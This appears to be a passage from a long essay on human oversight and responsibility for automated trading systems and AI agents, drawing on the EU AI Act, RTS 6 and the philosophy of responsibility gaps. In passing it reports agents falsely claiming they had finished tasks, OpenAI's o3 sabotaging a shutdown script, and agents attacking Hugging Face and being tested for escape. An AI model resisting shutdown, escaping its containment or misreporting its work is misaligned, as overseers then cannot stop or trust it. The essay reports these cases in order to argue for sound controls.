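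In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked participants to assign blame after reading about fatal crashes of cars that a person and a machine drove together. If only one had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the person or the machine. If both had, they put less blame on the machine. So people are inclined to blame a human supervisor when the machine goes wrong and the supervisor fails to step in.

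Regulators can resist this inclination. The SEC punished Knight Capital rather than its technician, and Citigroup paid the British fines for its faulty controls. The law required both firms to have working controls, which gave regulators grounds to penalize them besides the employee's mistake.

### Instructions instead of supervision

Several researchers accept much of this criticism and ask what would make oversight work. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) names four conditions: the overseer must have the power to change what happens, enough access to the relevant facts, enough self-control, and fitting intentions. Firms can easily forget the last condition. An operator whose bonus depends on how much the program trades may not want to stop it, even when able to.

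Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that these conditions are not enough for AI agents. Their example is an agent that handles a professor's letters and meetings, dozens of items an hour. If she approves each one, she might as well not have the agent. If she only reviews its work occasionally, she may find out too late that it has been turning down her students. Each refusal may look reasonable, because the students ask at short notice and the slot is already taken, so she can see the problem only in the pattern over a whole week.

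They propose that she do most of her supervising before the agent starts. She writes what they call a *normative agenda*, which has four kinds of content. Applied to the program that sells shares, if an AI agent did the selling, it might look like this:

- purposes: sell the client's 50,000 shares by the close
- authorisation boundaries: trade only this share, and never buy
- considerations: trade in an orderly way, and remember that news may be false
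- escalation triggers: stop and call the operator if the price falls 5 per cent in a minute

The agent works within the agenda. Afterwards the operator looks for patterns in the record of what it did and improves the agenda. Baum and colleagues think this meets a requirement of the theory of meaningful human control, that a system should respond to people's deeper reasons as well as their immediate orders.

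The agenda is a kind of specification, so it will have the same gaps described earlier in contracts and reward functions. Baum and colleagues accept this, and ask only for a written list that people keep revising, not a complete one. Whether that is enough depends on how much harm the agent can do before the next revision. The professor can apologise to a student she has neglected for a week, but an agenda for agents that attack computer systems needs to be right about which computers they may attack from the first version.

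The escalation triggers also bring back the problem of false alarms, since a trigger is a kind of monitor. If it goes off at harmless moments a thousand times for every real one, the operator will learn to ignore it. The proposal improves on ordinary monitoring in one respect: the operator can choose triggers for the few situations where their judgment is most valuable.

Baum and colleagues consider the objection that firms will meet their requirements only for show, with written agendas and regular inspections that change nothing. They reply that the requirements can't prevent this but do make it easier to recognise. The records may also be wrong. The paper cites a study by Shapira and colleagues in which agents sometimes reported finishing a task when they had not, which an operator who inspects only the agents' reports would miss. Baum and colleagues say nobody should use agents for high-risk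 work until developers can build ones that reliably follow an agenda and that people can inspect.

They leave out cases in which several agents negotiate with one another or several people share supervision, so they don't cover the 1,200 agents in OpenAI's evaluation or most markets.

### What the law asks of supervisors

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classifies as high-risk. Under *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias.

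In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act concentrates on the provider, who sells the system, and does too little about how design and working conditions cause the bias. The experiments support them, since the doctors in Pakistan had learned about AI and still followed bad advice.

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a law that came into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, that date applies to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, while the duties for AI built into products that other EU laws regulate start on 2 August 2028.

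Annex III's list of high-risk uses does not include trading. The closest section has four entries, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*: public benefits, the creditworthiness of individuals, the pricing of life and health insurance, and emergency calls. A bank that uses AI to decide on mortgages will need to meet Article 14. Clients also borrow against their existing securities to trade, and the European Commission's *Essential Services* says that AI used solely to decide on loans against such securities is outside the high-risk category. According to Linklaters, ESMA's briefing confirms that AI-based algorithmic trading is not a high-risk use, although transparency duties may apply if the system deals directly with people.

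Trading firms in the EU instead follow RTS 6, a technical standard that is older and more precise than the AI Act. Britain also adopted the standard, and the FCA publishes it.

| What supervisors need | AI Act, Article 14 | RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | No figure | Alerts within five seconds |
| Information | Means to monitor the system and interpret its output | Real-time alerts about unexpected trading |
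| Competence | Understanding of the system's limits; awareness of automation bias | Skills that the firm must specify, teach and regularly evaluate |
| Authority | Ability to disregard, override or reverse the output | Enough authority for risk staff to challenge the traders |
| Safe state | A stop button that brings the system to a halt in a safe state | Shutdown without disorderly trading; plans for open positions |

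RTS 6 supplements human supervision with automatic controls. Firms must automatically block orders that are unusually large or outside set price ranges. If an algorithm repeats its strategy more than a set number of times, the system must switch itself off until a designated person turns it back on, which lets a human intervene at a manageable pace.

A firm may let a blocked order through only in exceptional cases, after risk managers have checked it and a designated person has authorised it. Beck and colleagues' results suggest that this is a good place to require extra work, because releasing a blocked order is more dangerous than leaving it blocked. Citigroup's trader, by contrast, could dismiss hundreds of warnings with a few clicks, without involving anyone else.

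The American market access rule relies even more on automatic limits. It ended "naked" access, in which brokers let customers send orders to an exchange without checking them first. Brokers must now apply limits before each order goes out. With narrow exceptions, they must also keep direct and exclusive control of those limits, because customers shouldn't decide how much they are allowed to trade.

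Such rules still depend on people who understand the limits. FINRA's *Market Access*, which lists American examiners' findings at brokers, describes firms that relied on a vendor's controls without understanding how they worked, and firms that were unsure of their own thresholds. In Europe, ESMA reviewed firms' pre-trade controls in 2024 in response to a crash in Nordic shares that coincided with Citigroup's mistyped order.

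RTS 6 requires firms to retest an algorithm after a substantial change, but the rule was not designed for AI that changes gradually. Linklaters reports a warning that many small changes can add up to a large one that nobody has tested. A firm that retrains its network slightly every night could have a very different program by the end of the year, though no single change was substantial enough to require a new test.

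Baum and colleagues argue that supervision through an agenda could satisfy Article 14. This may be hard to reconcile with the article's wording, which calls for oversight while the system is in use. They reply that writing the agenda and inspecting the results are part of each use. A court might well accept that reply for a professor's letters but still want someone watching when an AI system sorts emergency calls.

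### What it costs to stop

A kill switch lets a supervisor stop a system without knowing what is wrong. That makes it seem the safest of the four arrangements, but a trading firm that stops its program still owns whatever the program has bought.

On the afternoon of the false bankruptcy report, the three-setting program sold 50,000 shares in two and a half minutes at an average of £6. If the operator had pressed the kill switch after one minute, the program would have sold only 20,000 shares, at an average of £8, and the client would still have held 30,000. Once the report turned out to be false and the price returned to £10, the client's loss would have been £40,000 instead of £200,000. If the report had been true and the shares had become worthless, the loss would have been £340,000. The operator had no way of knowing after one minute whether the report was true.

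Stopping can be worse for a firm that holds two positions that offset each other. For example, a program may buy £100 million of shares and sell futures of the same value, so that a general fall in the market costs the firm almost nothing. If someone stops the program after it buys the shares but before it sells the futures, a 5 per cent fall in the market would cost the firm £5 million. This is why RTS 6 requires firms to have a policy for using the kill switch and a plan for managing the positions that remain, and to test these arrangements every year.

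ESMA (2017) said that, in practice, the rule does not require a kill switch to be a single button that cancels all orders of all kinds. As a backup, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to be able to cancel a member's orders if the member asks and is technically unable to do it. Such a service could have helped Knight Capital.

One firm that stops trading hardly affects a large market, but many firms that stop together can cause the harm each is trying to avoid. In the flash crash of 2010, many automated traders paused when prices moved sharply, as their owners had designed them to. Each pause was prudent, but together they removed most of the buyers, so some shares traded at one cent.

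Exchanges can stop everyone at once with a circuit breaker, which halts trading when prices have moved by a set amount, giving people time to find out what is going on. The five-second pause in the E-mini in 2010 may have worked this way. But traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that paused trading after a fall of 5 per cent and closed the market for the day after 7 per cent. It closed the market twice in the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of the opening, and the regulator then suspended it. Many observers thought it had made the selling worse.

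Breeden's market-wide kill switch for faulty AI models is still only an idea. In the speech, Breeden listed it among questions that simulations could explore, along with whether agents' objectives could include public policy aims. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* makes it sound more advanced. Members of Parliament had complained in January that the Bank and the FCA were taking a "wait-and-see approach" to AI in finance.

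A switch aimed at faulty models would be harder to use than a circuit breaker, because somebody would first have to establish that a model was at fault and identify its orders. RTS 6 requires a firm to know which algorithm and which trader or client is behind each order, but it does not require anyone to record which company's language model the algorithm uses. A circuit breaker is triggered by price alone, so it can act within seconds and works equally well if the cause is a typing error.

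AI agents outside finance may have no safe state either. If an operator stops an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system, some records may be in the old system, some in the new one and some in neither. The developer can prevent this by having the agent work in small steps that people can undo, but this slows the agent down and isn't possible for everything, such as an e-mail that the recipient has already read.

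The agent must also be unable to disable the stop mechanism. In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that a script would shut down the computer before they had finished. OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Much like the price limit on the selling program, the switch should be in a separate system that the agent cannot change. OpenAI had intended a similar separation for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so developers also have to test whether it holds.

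## If nobody could have predicted the outcome, is anybody to blame?

A firm can test its program, set sensible limits and keep a working kill switch, and the program may still do harm that nobody at the firm foresaw. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that in some such cases it would be unjust to blame anyone. Philosophers have debated whether he was right ever since.

### Matthias's argument

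Matthias thinks that whoever controls an ordinary machine is responsible for what it does. The manufacturer tells the operator what the machine will do, and an operator who uses it on those terms accepts responsibility for the results. The same applies even to a candle, because everyone knows how candles burn. Someone who burns their house down while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

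A machine that learns doesn't fit this scheme. One of Matthias's examples is an office lift that adapts to traffic by trial and error while in use. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually get as short as possible, but could not have predicted or prevented this particular wait. Learning by trial and error requires making errors, so the wait isn't a defect in the usual sense either.

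His argument has five steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. A machine that keeps learning changes its own rules, so its makers and operators can neither predict nor sufficiently control what it does in a particular case.
3. Therefore, none of them is responsible for what it does in that case.
4. Nobody else is responsible either.
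5. So society must either give up such machines or accept harms for which nobody is responsible.

Matthias thought giving up opaque algorithms was unrealistic, because simple programs that people can check are not good enough for tasks such as medical diagnosis. In 2023, he said in The Irish Times' *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI* that the gap was widening into a "responsibility abyss".

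The argument about the lift, which keeps learning, applies almost unchanged to a large network with fixed weights, because the network's makers can't predict what it will do in an untried case either.

Engineers can still know something in advance about a program's errors. *Learning robots and human responsibility* (Marino and Tamburrini, 2006) examines a demanding kind of guarantee called *probably approximately correct* learning. For some tasks, engineers who train a program on enough random examples can prove that, with a probability of, say, 95 per cent, it will be wrong in at most 1 per cent of cases. A network that decides once a minute from three o'clock until half past four each trading day makes about 22,500 decisions a year. Even if the guarantee holds, about 225 of them could be wrong, and the engineers don't know which ones or how much damage they will do. The guarantee also assumes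 that future cases resemble the examples, which they may not in a panic.

Matthias dismissed statistical knowledge of this kind, writing that there is no guarantee against errors even if 97 per cent of lifts perform within 1 per cent of their best. But people usually expect those who run a risk to know roughly how large it is, not when it will cause harm.

### Autonomous weapons and the wish to punish

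Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. He imagined a weapon that decides, without malfunctioning, to bomb soldiers who are trying to surrender. As Johnson explains, Sparrow considered whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine itself could be responsible. He thought the programmers could not be responsible for choices they could neither control nor predict. The officer sent the weapon out but did not choose the target. The machine chose the target, but nobody can meaningfully punish it because it cannot suffer.

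Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical, because somebody must be responsible for the deaths in a war. He and Matthias agreed that there was a responsibility gap but disagreed about how to respond to it. An army can refuse to use a weapon more easily than a society can do without all learning machines.

When a machine does serious harm, people may want to punish someone, even though the machine is not a fitting target and its makers may have done nothing wrong. In 2016 John Danaher, a lecturer at the University of Galway, called this a *retribution gap*. One danger is that people will settle for a scapegoat. Something similar happened to Sarao after the flash crash of 2010. He deserved punishment for deceiving other traders, but many people also blamed him for the crash, which he probably didn't cause.

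### Four gaps instead of one

These arguments all concern blame or punishment. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) find this focus too narrow. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, they distinguish four kinds of responsibility and argue that AI can create a gap in each.

*Culpability* means deserving blame for a wrong. A culpability gap arises when a harm was avoidable but everyone involved has a good excuse. For example, 11 firms might happen to run copies of the three-setting program, which push one another's sales up until the price collapses. Each firm has an excuse if it could not fairly have been expected to find out about the other ten.

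*Moral accountability* is the everyday duty to explain one's reasons to other people. If a client asks why her shares were sold for £6, a trader who left the sale to a network may be able to say only that the network usually does well. The trader may have done nothing wrong, but the client still has no explanation.

*Public accountability* is the duty of officials to explain their actions to a public forum, such as a court or a parliament. A regulator might fine a firm for spoofing because a private vendor's AI flagged its orders. If the vendor keeps the method secret and the regulator's staff don't understand it, nobody can properly justify the fine in court. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci attribute this gap in accountability partly to digital decision-making systems, which move discretion from officials to programmers and data analysts whose work the public rarely sees. Outsourcing adds to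 the problem because private companies may not want to disclose how their systems work.

*Active responsibility* is the duty to prevent harm and promote shared goals before anything goes wrong. Engineers who train a selling network to raise as much money as possible may believe that only the regulator is responsible for keeping markets orderly. Others may recognize that they share this responsibility but lack the skill or courage to object when their managers want the network deployed quickly.

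Closing one gap can leave the others open. If researchers work out six months later why the network sold at £6, the client gets an explanation, but the operator still had only two and a half minutes to act. Even without an explanation, a manager may be culpable for using a system that she knew nobody could explain. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that these problems existed before learning machines, because large bureaucracies and companies could already do harm for which no individual was clearly to blame.

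### Tracking and tracing

The remedy that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci favour is *meaningful human control*, an idea from the debate on autonomous weapons that Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed into a theory in 2018. It has two conditions:

- *Tracking*: the whole system, meaning the program together with the people and rules around it, responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts.
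- *Tracing*: for each relevant action of the system, at least one person involved in its design or use understands well enough what it can and cannot do. The same person also knows that others may rightly hold them responsible for it, and is able to live up to that role.

Neither condition requires anyone to predict a particular order, so people can have this kind of control over an unpredictable system.

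On the afternoon of the false bankruptcy report, the three-setting program met the tracing condition, because its designer understood every line and, we can assume, accepted that she would have to answer for it. It didn't meet the tracking condition, because the client wanted a fair price and the doubtful report was a reason to wait, but the program sold faster. The operator could have responded to that reason instead, but two and a half minutes was too short to check the report. A cap on the program's speed would have given the operator time to telephone the company and stop the sale. The system as a whole could then have met the tracking condition with the same selling rule.

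The reverse can happen with a network bought from a vendor. Suppose it sells slowly when the news is doubtful and faster when the client needs cash, so it tracks the client's reasons well. The vendor's engineers know that it has never been trained on a day when the exchange halted trading, but they assume that its use is the firm's responsibility. The firm's manager accepts that responsibility but believes the network can cope with anything. Nobody both knows the danger and accepts responsibility for it, as the tracing condition requires, though a single conversation between the engineers and the manager could fix that.

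The theory doesn't specify whose reasons count. If only Sarao's do, his spoofing program was under meaningful human control, because it followed his wishes closely and he understood what it did. If the reasons of the regulator and other traders also count, the program failed the tracking condition. People therefore have to agree on what a system should respond to before using the theory to judge it.

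### Does responsibility require control?

Marino and Tamburrini deny that responsibility always requires control over the outcome. Parents can be responsible for damage their children do, pet owners for their animals and manufacturers for their products. Manufacturers are often held responsible on the grounds that whoever takes the profit should also bear the losses. In such cases, people decide which kinds of damage are tolerable and how to share out the compensation, without first having to find somebody who controlled what happened.

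This is a good reply to anyone who fears that the victims of learning machines must go uncompensated. It doesn't show that anybody is to blame, and Marino and Tamburrini don't claim that it does. They say the alleged gap concerns only moral responsibility, and they propose using another, equally traditional kind of responsibility instead.

Johnson objects that technology doesn't force a gap on anyone. Engineers can design machines that nobody understands, machines that people can control, or something in between, and funders, regulators and buyers influence which get built. She worries that calling the gap inevitable makes people comfortable with it and distracts them from designing machines that people can answer for. But Johnson is mainly concerned with accountability. A society can decide that a manager must answer for what a network does, but it can't make her guilty of a wrong simply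 by deciding that she is.

Daniel Tigard (2021) denies that there is any responsibility gap. He argues that people's ways of holding one another responsible are varied and flexible enough to deal with AI. His argument is convincing for explanations and apologies, which people often owe without being at fault, but less convincing for blame.

Johannes Himmelreich (2019) challenges Matthias and Sparrow more directly, because he accepts that responsibility requires control and argues that commanders have it. A commander who decides whether to send out an autonomous weapon has some control over whether it does harm, even without choosing its targets.

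### Deployment as a choice

The same is true of a manager who authorises a selling network, because she decides whether it trades, even though she doesn't choose its orders. Drunk drivers who can't brake in time are to blame even though they could not have done better at that moment, because they chose to drink and then drive. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply similar reasoning to a military commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable system that then kills civilians unlawfully, and to a car company manager who puts a car on the road knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict what it will do. They find developers a more controversial case, because developers have less power over such decisions.

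Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers. He calls this a separate issue and adds that there might not have been a safe alternative. But it bears on his main argument, because responsibility plausibly requires knowing what kind of harm may happen, not which particular harm. A driver who speeds past a school and hits a child is responsible even though she couldn't have known which child she would hit. Makers of learning machines can often know the kind of harm their machines may do, though usually not the particular harm. Matthias's argument works only if "knowledge" means the same thing in both premises, and on either meaning at least one premise is doubtful.

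Deploying something unpredictable isn't always wrong, just as keeping a dog isn't. Whether it is wrong depends on how large the risk is, who bears it and what it would cost to reduce it. Suppose a selling network raises £300 a day more for clients than the 10 per cent rule would, but on one day in a thousand it sells into a panic and loses a client £200,000. The average loss is £200 a day, which is less than the gain, so the network is still worth having. A cap on its speed would cost £20 a day in slower sales and reduce the loss on the bad day to £40,000, saving an average of £160 a day. A firm that knows this and leaves out the cap is careless, even though nobody can predict which day will be the bad one.

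Averages can also hide unfairness, for example if one client bears the whole loss and a thousand others share the gains. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, therefore require people to reduce the total risk and minimise the risk to each person. Simpson and Müller argue that even if people do both, some accidents will still be nobody's fault, as when a well-built bridge collapses, and that society can accept this. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but object that it is still unclear what reasonable care means for AI, and that engineers should not decide this alone.

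### A careful deployer

The hardest case for those who reject Matthias's argument is a firm that has taken every reasonable precaution. In a hypothetical example, the firm has tested its selling network for a year, capped its speed, started with small orders and had somebody watch it throughout. One afternoon the network sells a client's shares in an unusual rhythm, within all its limits and at good prices. A pension company's fraud detector, also a well-tested network, reads the public record of trades and responds to the rhythm by freezing all payments. As a result, 3,000 pensioners go without money for three days. Nothing like this has happened before, and nobody at either company had any reason to expect it.

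This kind of harm was unforeseen, and Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, asks who, if anyone, is morally responsible for such harms. The firm knew that programs can affect other programs, but that knowledge was too general to count as foreseeing this kind of harm. Any harm is foreseeable if it is described vaguely enough, and this description suggests no precaution that the firm hadn't already taken.

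Matthias's conclusion that nobody is to blame seems right here. But he meant his argument to cover a whole class of machines, and in this case the conclusion depends on those involved having taken great care and on the harm being of a new kind. The excuse also works only once, because trading firms and pension companies now know that such harm can happen. The next firm that ignores the danger has no excuse, just as nobody today could excuse a runaway computer worm by its novelty.

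The excuse is weaker for AI agents than for a selling program. A company that gives an agent a computer and a network connection knows the agent might do many kinds of harm, even if it can't list them all. Some precautions don't require a list, such as restricting what the agent can reach and letting it take only steps that people can undo. OpenAI didn't need to foresee an attack on Hugging Face in particular to test whether its agents could get out.

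Huzeyfe Demirtas compares careful deployers to a soldier who takes all reasonable precautions, shoots an arrow and kills someone he had no reason to expect there. Demirtas thinks the soldier isn't responsible for the death. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025), replies that an AI can do harm without malfunctioning, because it can "unexpectedly function". The selling network did that, which makes it different from the arrow, but the difference doesn't seem to affect blame, which depends on what the people involved could have foreseen and done.

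### Is a gap always bad?

Champagne mainly argues against Peter Königs, who accepts that responsibility gaps may exist but doesn't think they matter much. According to Königs, anyone whose negligence, recklessness or malice led a system to cause harm is to blame, however autonomous the system is. So gaps can arise only when nobody was careless or malicious, as in the pension case, and people still have every reason to take care.

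Champagne thinks this position contradicts itself. Nobody can say that a calamity has happened and that it isn't bad, because a calamity is bad by definition. He thinks the same is true of a responsibility gap, since responsibility is good and "gap" means that it is missing.

Whether this works depends on how "responsibility gap" is defined. The review article *Responsibility Gaps* defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility the leading theories can assign and how much people's firm intuitions require. A gap in this sense means that something is wrong, even if only with the theories or the intuitions. But many writers use the term for any case in which an artificial agent does harm and nobody is responsible. On that definition, Königs can accept gaps just as people accept that nobody is responsible for a hurricane. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025)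 compares such definitions and concludes that the concept is defective and should be split into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

Champagne also argues that Königs underestimates what autonomy means. In his view, if a robot truly makes its own decisions, no causal link connects those decisions to the people who built it, so nobody can call those people negligent. No trained network is autonomous in this sense. Its engineers' choices of data, objective and limits help cause every order it sends, even if the engineers can't predict the orders. If they leave past panics out of the training data, for instance, the network will probably behave differently in the next one. Champagne writes that nobody has yet built robots that can make their own decisions, so his argument, if it works, applies to future machines.

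Danaher has since come to think that some gaps may be good. He told The Irish Times that when doctors must choose which patient gets a ventilator, either choice can leave a moral stain on them, and an AI could spare them this. Matthias replied that letting an AI decide would be worse than rolling dice, because dice are at least random, whereas an AI applies values nobody can see. His reply is strong against an opaque system but weaker if the public has agreed on the rule beforehand and can check that the program follows it.

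### From responsibility gaps to control gaps

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argue that there are no responsibility gaps. Either the harm is blameless, so no blame is missing, or somebody is indirectly to blame, such as a designer, a manufacturer or a regulator. They think people should instead ask whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. If it isn't, they say there is a *control gap*, meaning that the machine can cause things to happen but lacks the kind of control over them that would keep the risk acceptable.

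A selling network can send thousands of orders, but it cannot recognise that ruining the client is a reason to stop. If no person or separate limit makes up for this, there is a control gap from the moment the firm switches the network on, even if the network never does any harm. The idea is useful in practice because people can find and close a control gap before any harm occurs, whereas they start looking for somebody to blame only afterwards.

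*Artificial agents*, by Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, suggests four ways to close a control gap: turn the machine into a moral agent, provide meaningful human control, use safety engineering, or use social control. Nobody knows how to make a selling network into a moral agent, but a trading firm and its regulator can use the other three. For example, the firm can cap the network's speed, which is safety engineering, and the regulator can inspect and fine the firm, which is a form of social control.

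The change of subject has a drawback. If the selling network's risk was acceptable, there was no control gap in the pension case. But the pensioners still went three days without money and may feel that somebody owes them an explanation.

### Taking responsibility voluntarily

Even if nobody could have predicted the outcome, somebody could volunteer to take responsibility for it. In 2015 Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a person could accept blame in advance for whatever an autonomous robot does. A military commander, for instance, would agree to bear the blame and punishment for harm done by the weapons under her command. Maximilian Kiener rejects this and argues for taking responsibility after the harm has happened. In his view, people then take on answerability rather than blame or punishment. He compares this to consent, saying that people can make themselves answerable by declaring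 that they are, just as they can make something permissible by agreeing to it.

Kiener's version seems more defensible in a case like the pensioners'. The trading firm's manager could tell them that she will find out what happened, explain it and see that it doesn't happen again. She would then owe them these things, even though she had done nothing wrong. It is much harder to see how she could make herself guilty just by saying so. She could accept a punishment she doesn't deserve, but that might satisfy the public's wish for retribution without being just.

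Accepting responsibility in advance can make people more careful. Champagne argues that companies will put safety first, or severely limit their use of AI, only if they publicly accept real consequences for whatever goes wrong. But a company could also pay a junior employee to sign for the risk, which would create the moral crumple zone that Elish describes. The person who accepts responsibility should therefore have the power to refuse or stop the deployment. Accepting responsibility afterwards depends on somebody coming forward, and firms may be less willing to do that when they have more to explain.

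### Facts, and what blame is for

Some of these disagreements are about facts. One is whether makers can foresee the kinds of harm their systems will do, and the answer may differ between a lift and an AI agent. Another is whether people become careless when they expect to escape blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci expect they will, whereas Königs thinks people still have an incentive to take care because carelessness still deserves blame. Researchers could test this, for example by comparing firms' safety spending before and after a change in who has to answer for accidents.

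Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that the debate repeats older disputes about responsibility. They think one of the main open questions is how much importance to give to *reactive attitudes*, feelings such as resentment and gratitude that people have in response to how others treat them.

If the purpose of blame is to make people careful, blaming the trading firm for the frozen pensions would achieve little, because the firm was already careful. It might still discourage other firms from using such networks, and some people would welcome that. But if blame expresses resentment that a wrongdoer deserves, blaming the firm would be unjust, even if it did some good. People who hold this view may also think that if the pensioners have nobody they can fairly resent, they lose something that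 money can't fully replace. Someone who sees blame only as a tool can ask whether compulsory insurance would work better.

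## How can responsibility be divided when many people and programs contributed?

A harm can also seem to be nobody's fault because so many people contributed to it. Suppose a client loses £100,000 when an AI agent sells her shares after a false news report. One company trained the language model, a vendor adapted it for trading, a data supplier passed on the report, a manager approved the agent, and an operator was monitoring it and eleven other agents. Each did something small or permitted, and most could not see what the others were doing. The vendor assumed that the supplier checked its reports, and the supplier assumed that its customers did.

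The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) analysed this *problem of many hands* in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. He thought the usual responses, which rely on hierarchical or collective responsibility, distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each official helped cause the result and did so voluntarily.

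The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the same problem in computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which she wrote with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, sets out the four levels at which she found it. No single person in a software company makes all the decisions. Several groups of engineers write different parts of a program, often using other people's code. The program depends on other programs and runs on hardware that can also fail.

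Machine learning adds more contributors. Some people choose the data and pass their work to others who choose the type of model, then others train and compare versions, and others monitor the chosen version in use. Many developers also start from a general-purpose model trained by another company, which is also the work of many people. If that company did not say clearly what its model was suitable for, it may share the blame for a bad use of it. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless think the difficulty of tracing such harms is a technical problem people can solve, not a limit on what anyone can know.

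### "Someone else would have done it"

Suppose eleven firms' programs sell at the same time and the price crashes, although any six would have been enough to cause the crash. Each firm can truthfully say that the crash would have happened without it. Thompson (2017) replies in *Designing Responsibility* that if this excuse works for one contributor, it works for all, and then nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary without the other acts that made it superfluous.

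The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn a similar idea into a number. They define a contributor's *degree of responsibility* for an outcome as

1/(*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this contributor. Anyone who is not a cause at all has degree 0. In the crash, five of the other ten programs would have to stop selling. Six would then be left, and the price would crash only if this one sold too. So *k* is 5, and each program has degree 1/6.

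The degrees of responsibility can be quite different for the client's £100,000 loss. Suppose three safeguards failed: the vendor's filter for false news, the firm's cap on selling speed and the operator's alarm. Any one of them would have prevented the loss if it had worked. The loss therefore depends on the filter without any other change, so *k* is 0 and the filter's failure has degree 1. The same is true of the cap and the alarm.

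| Case | *k* | Degree of each | Sum of degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven programs sold; any one would have been enough | 10 | 1/11 | 1 |
| Eleven programs sold; any six would have been enough | 5 | 1/6 | 11/6 |
| Eleven programs sold; the crash needed all of them | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Three safeguards failed; any one would have stopped the loss | 0 | 1 | 3 |

A contributor's degree of responsibility therefore falls when the outcome could have happened without some of the others, not just because there are many of them. In firms with several layers of protection, the people in charge of each layer may feel that the other layers make theirs less important. But if all the layers fail, each failure has degree 1.

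The degrees need not add up to 1, so they can't be used directly to divide a loss. The Shapley value, from game theory, is a standard way to get shares that do. Each contributor's share is based on the difference they make when contributors are added one at a time, averaged over all possible orders. Here it would assign a third of the loss to each failed safeguard and an eleventh of the crash to each program. Chockler and Halpern mention that Halpern was working on a definition of this kind.

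The formula also doesn't account for the size of each contribution. If one program sold 90,000 shares and another sold 10,000, and either sale alone would have caused a crash, each has degree 1/2. Chockler and Halpern suggest weighting the contributions, which would give 9/10 and 1/10. Their own example is less convincing. Two people dump 900 and 100 pounds of garbage on a porch that can bear 999, and they give each person degree 1/2. By their definition each has degree 1, because removing either load would have kept the porch from collapsing.

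The formula also does not distinguish a filter that fails every week from a cap that has never failed. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined definition of causation that takes normality into account, because normality is well known to affect what people call a cause.

The degree of responsibility measures causal contribution. Chockler and Halpern define a separate *degree of blame*, which is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given what they believed before acting. In their example, one of ten marksmen in a firing squad has a live bullet, but none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have degree of blame 1/10.

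Suppose one of the eleven trading firms thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the other ten were running similar programs, and a 90 per cent chance that none were. Its degree of blame for the crash is 0.1 × 1/6, or 1/60. If a regulator had told it about the other ten, the figure would be 1/6. Chockler and Halpern note that a court may care more about what someone should have known than about what they did know. Their measure differs from ordinary blame because a firm that sold for an excellent reason gets the same number as one that sold to cause a panic. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, and say that moral questions require both.

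### Can there be too little responsibility to go round?

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, are concerned with cases in which the shares that individuals can fairly bear add up to less than 1. Their preprint, from April 2026, presents what they call the Accountability Incompleteness Theorem. It concerns groups of people and AI agents in which each member, human or not, can receive a share of responsibility for an outcome. The shares must meet four conditions, or axioms:

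- *Attributability*: anyone with a share made a causal difference to the outcome.
- *Foreseeability bound*: nobody's share is larger than the probability they could have given the outcome, knowing what they knew and what they were about to do.
- *Non-vacuity*: at least one member has more than a trivial share.
- *Completeness*: the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies to groups that contain a feedback loop between people and AI agents. For example, a trader instructs one agent, which instructs a second, and the trader watches the second agent's trades before giving the next instruction. The theorem also depends on how independent the agents are, which Tibebu and Shemtaga call *compound autonomy*. They multiply the probability that an agent acts in a way its supervisor would not have approved by the fraction of its beliefs that the supervisor can't infer. If these are 0.9 and 0.8, the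 agent's compound autonomy is 0.72.

The proof has four steps:

1. Some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, so by attributability nobody else can have a share.
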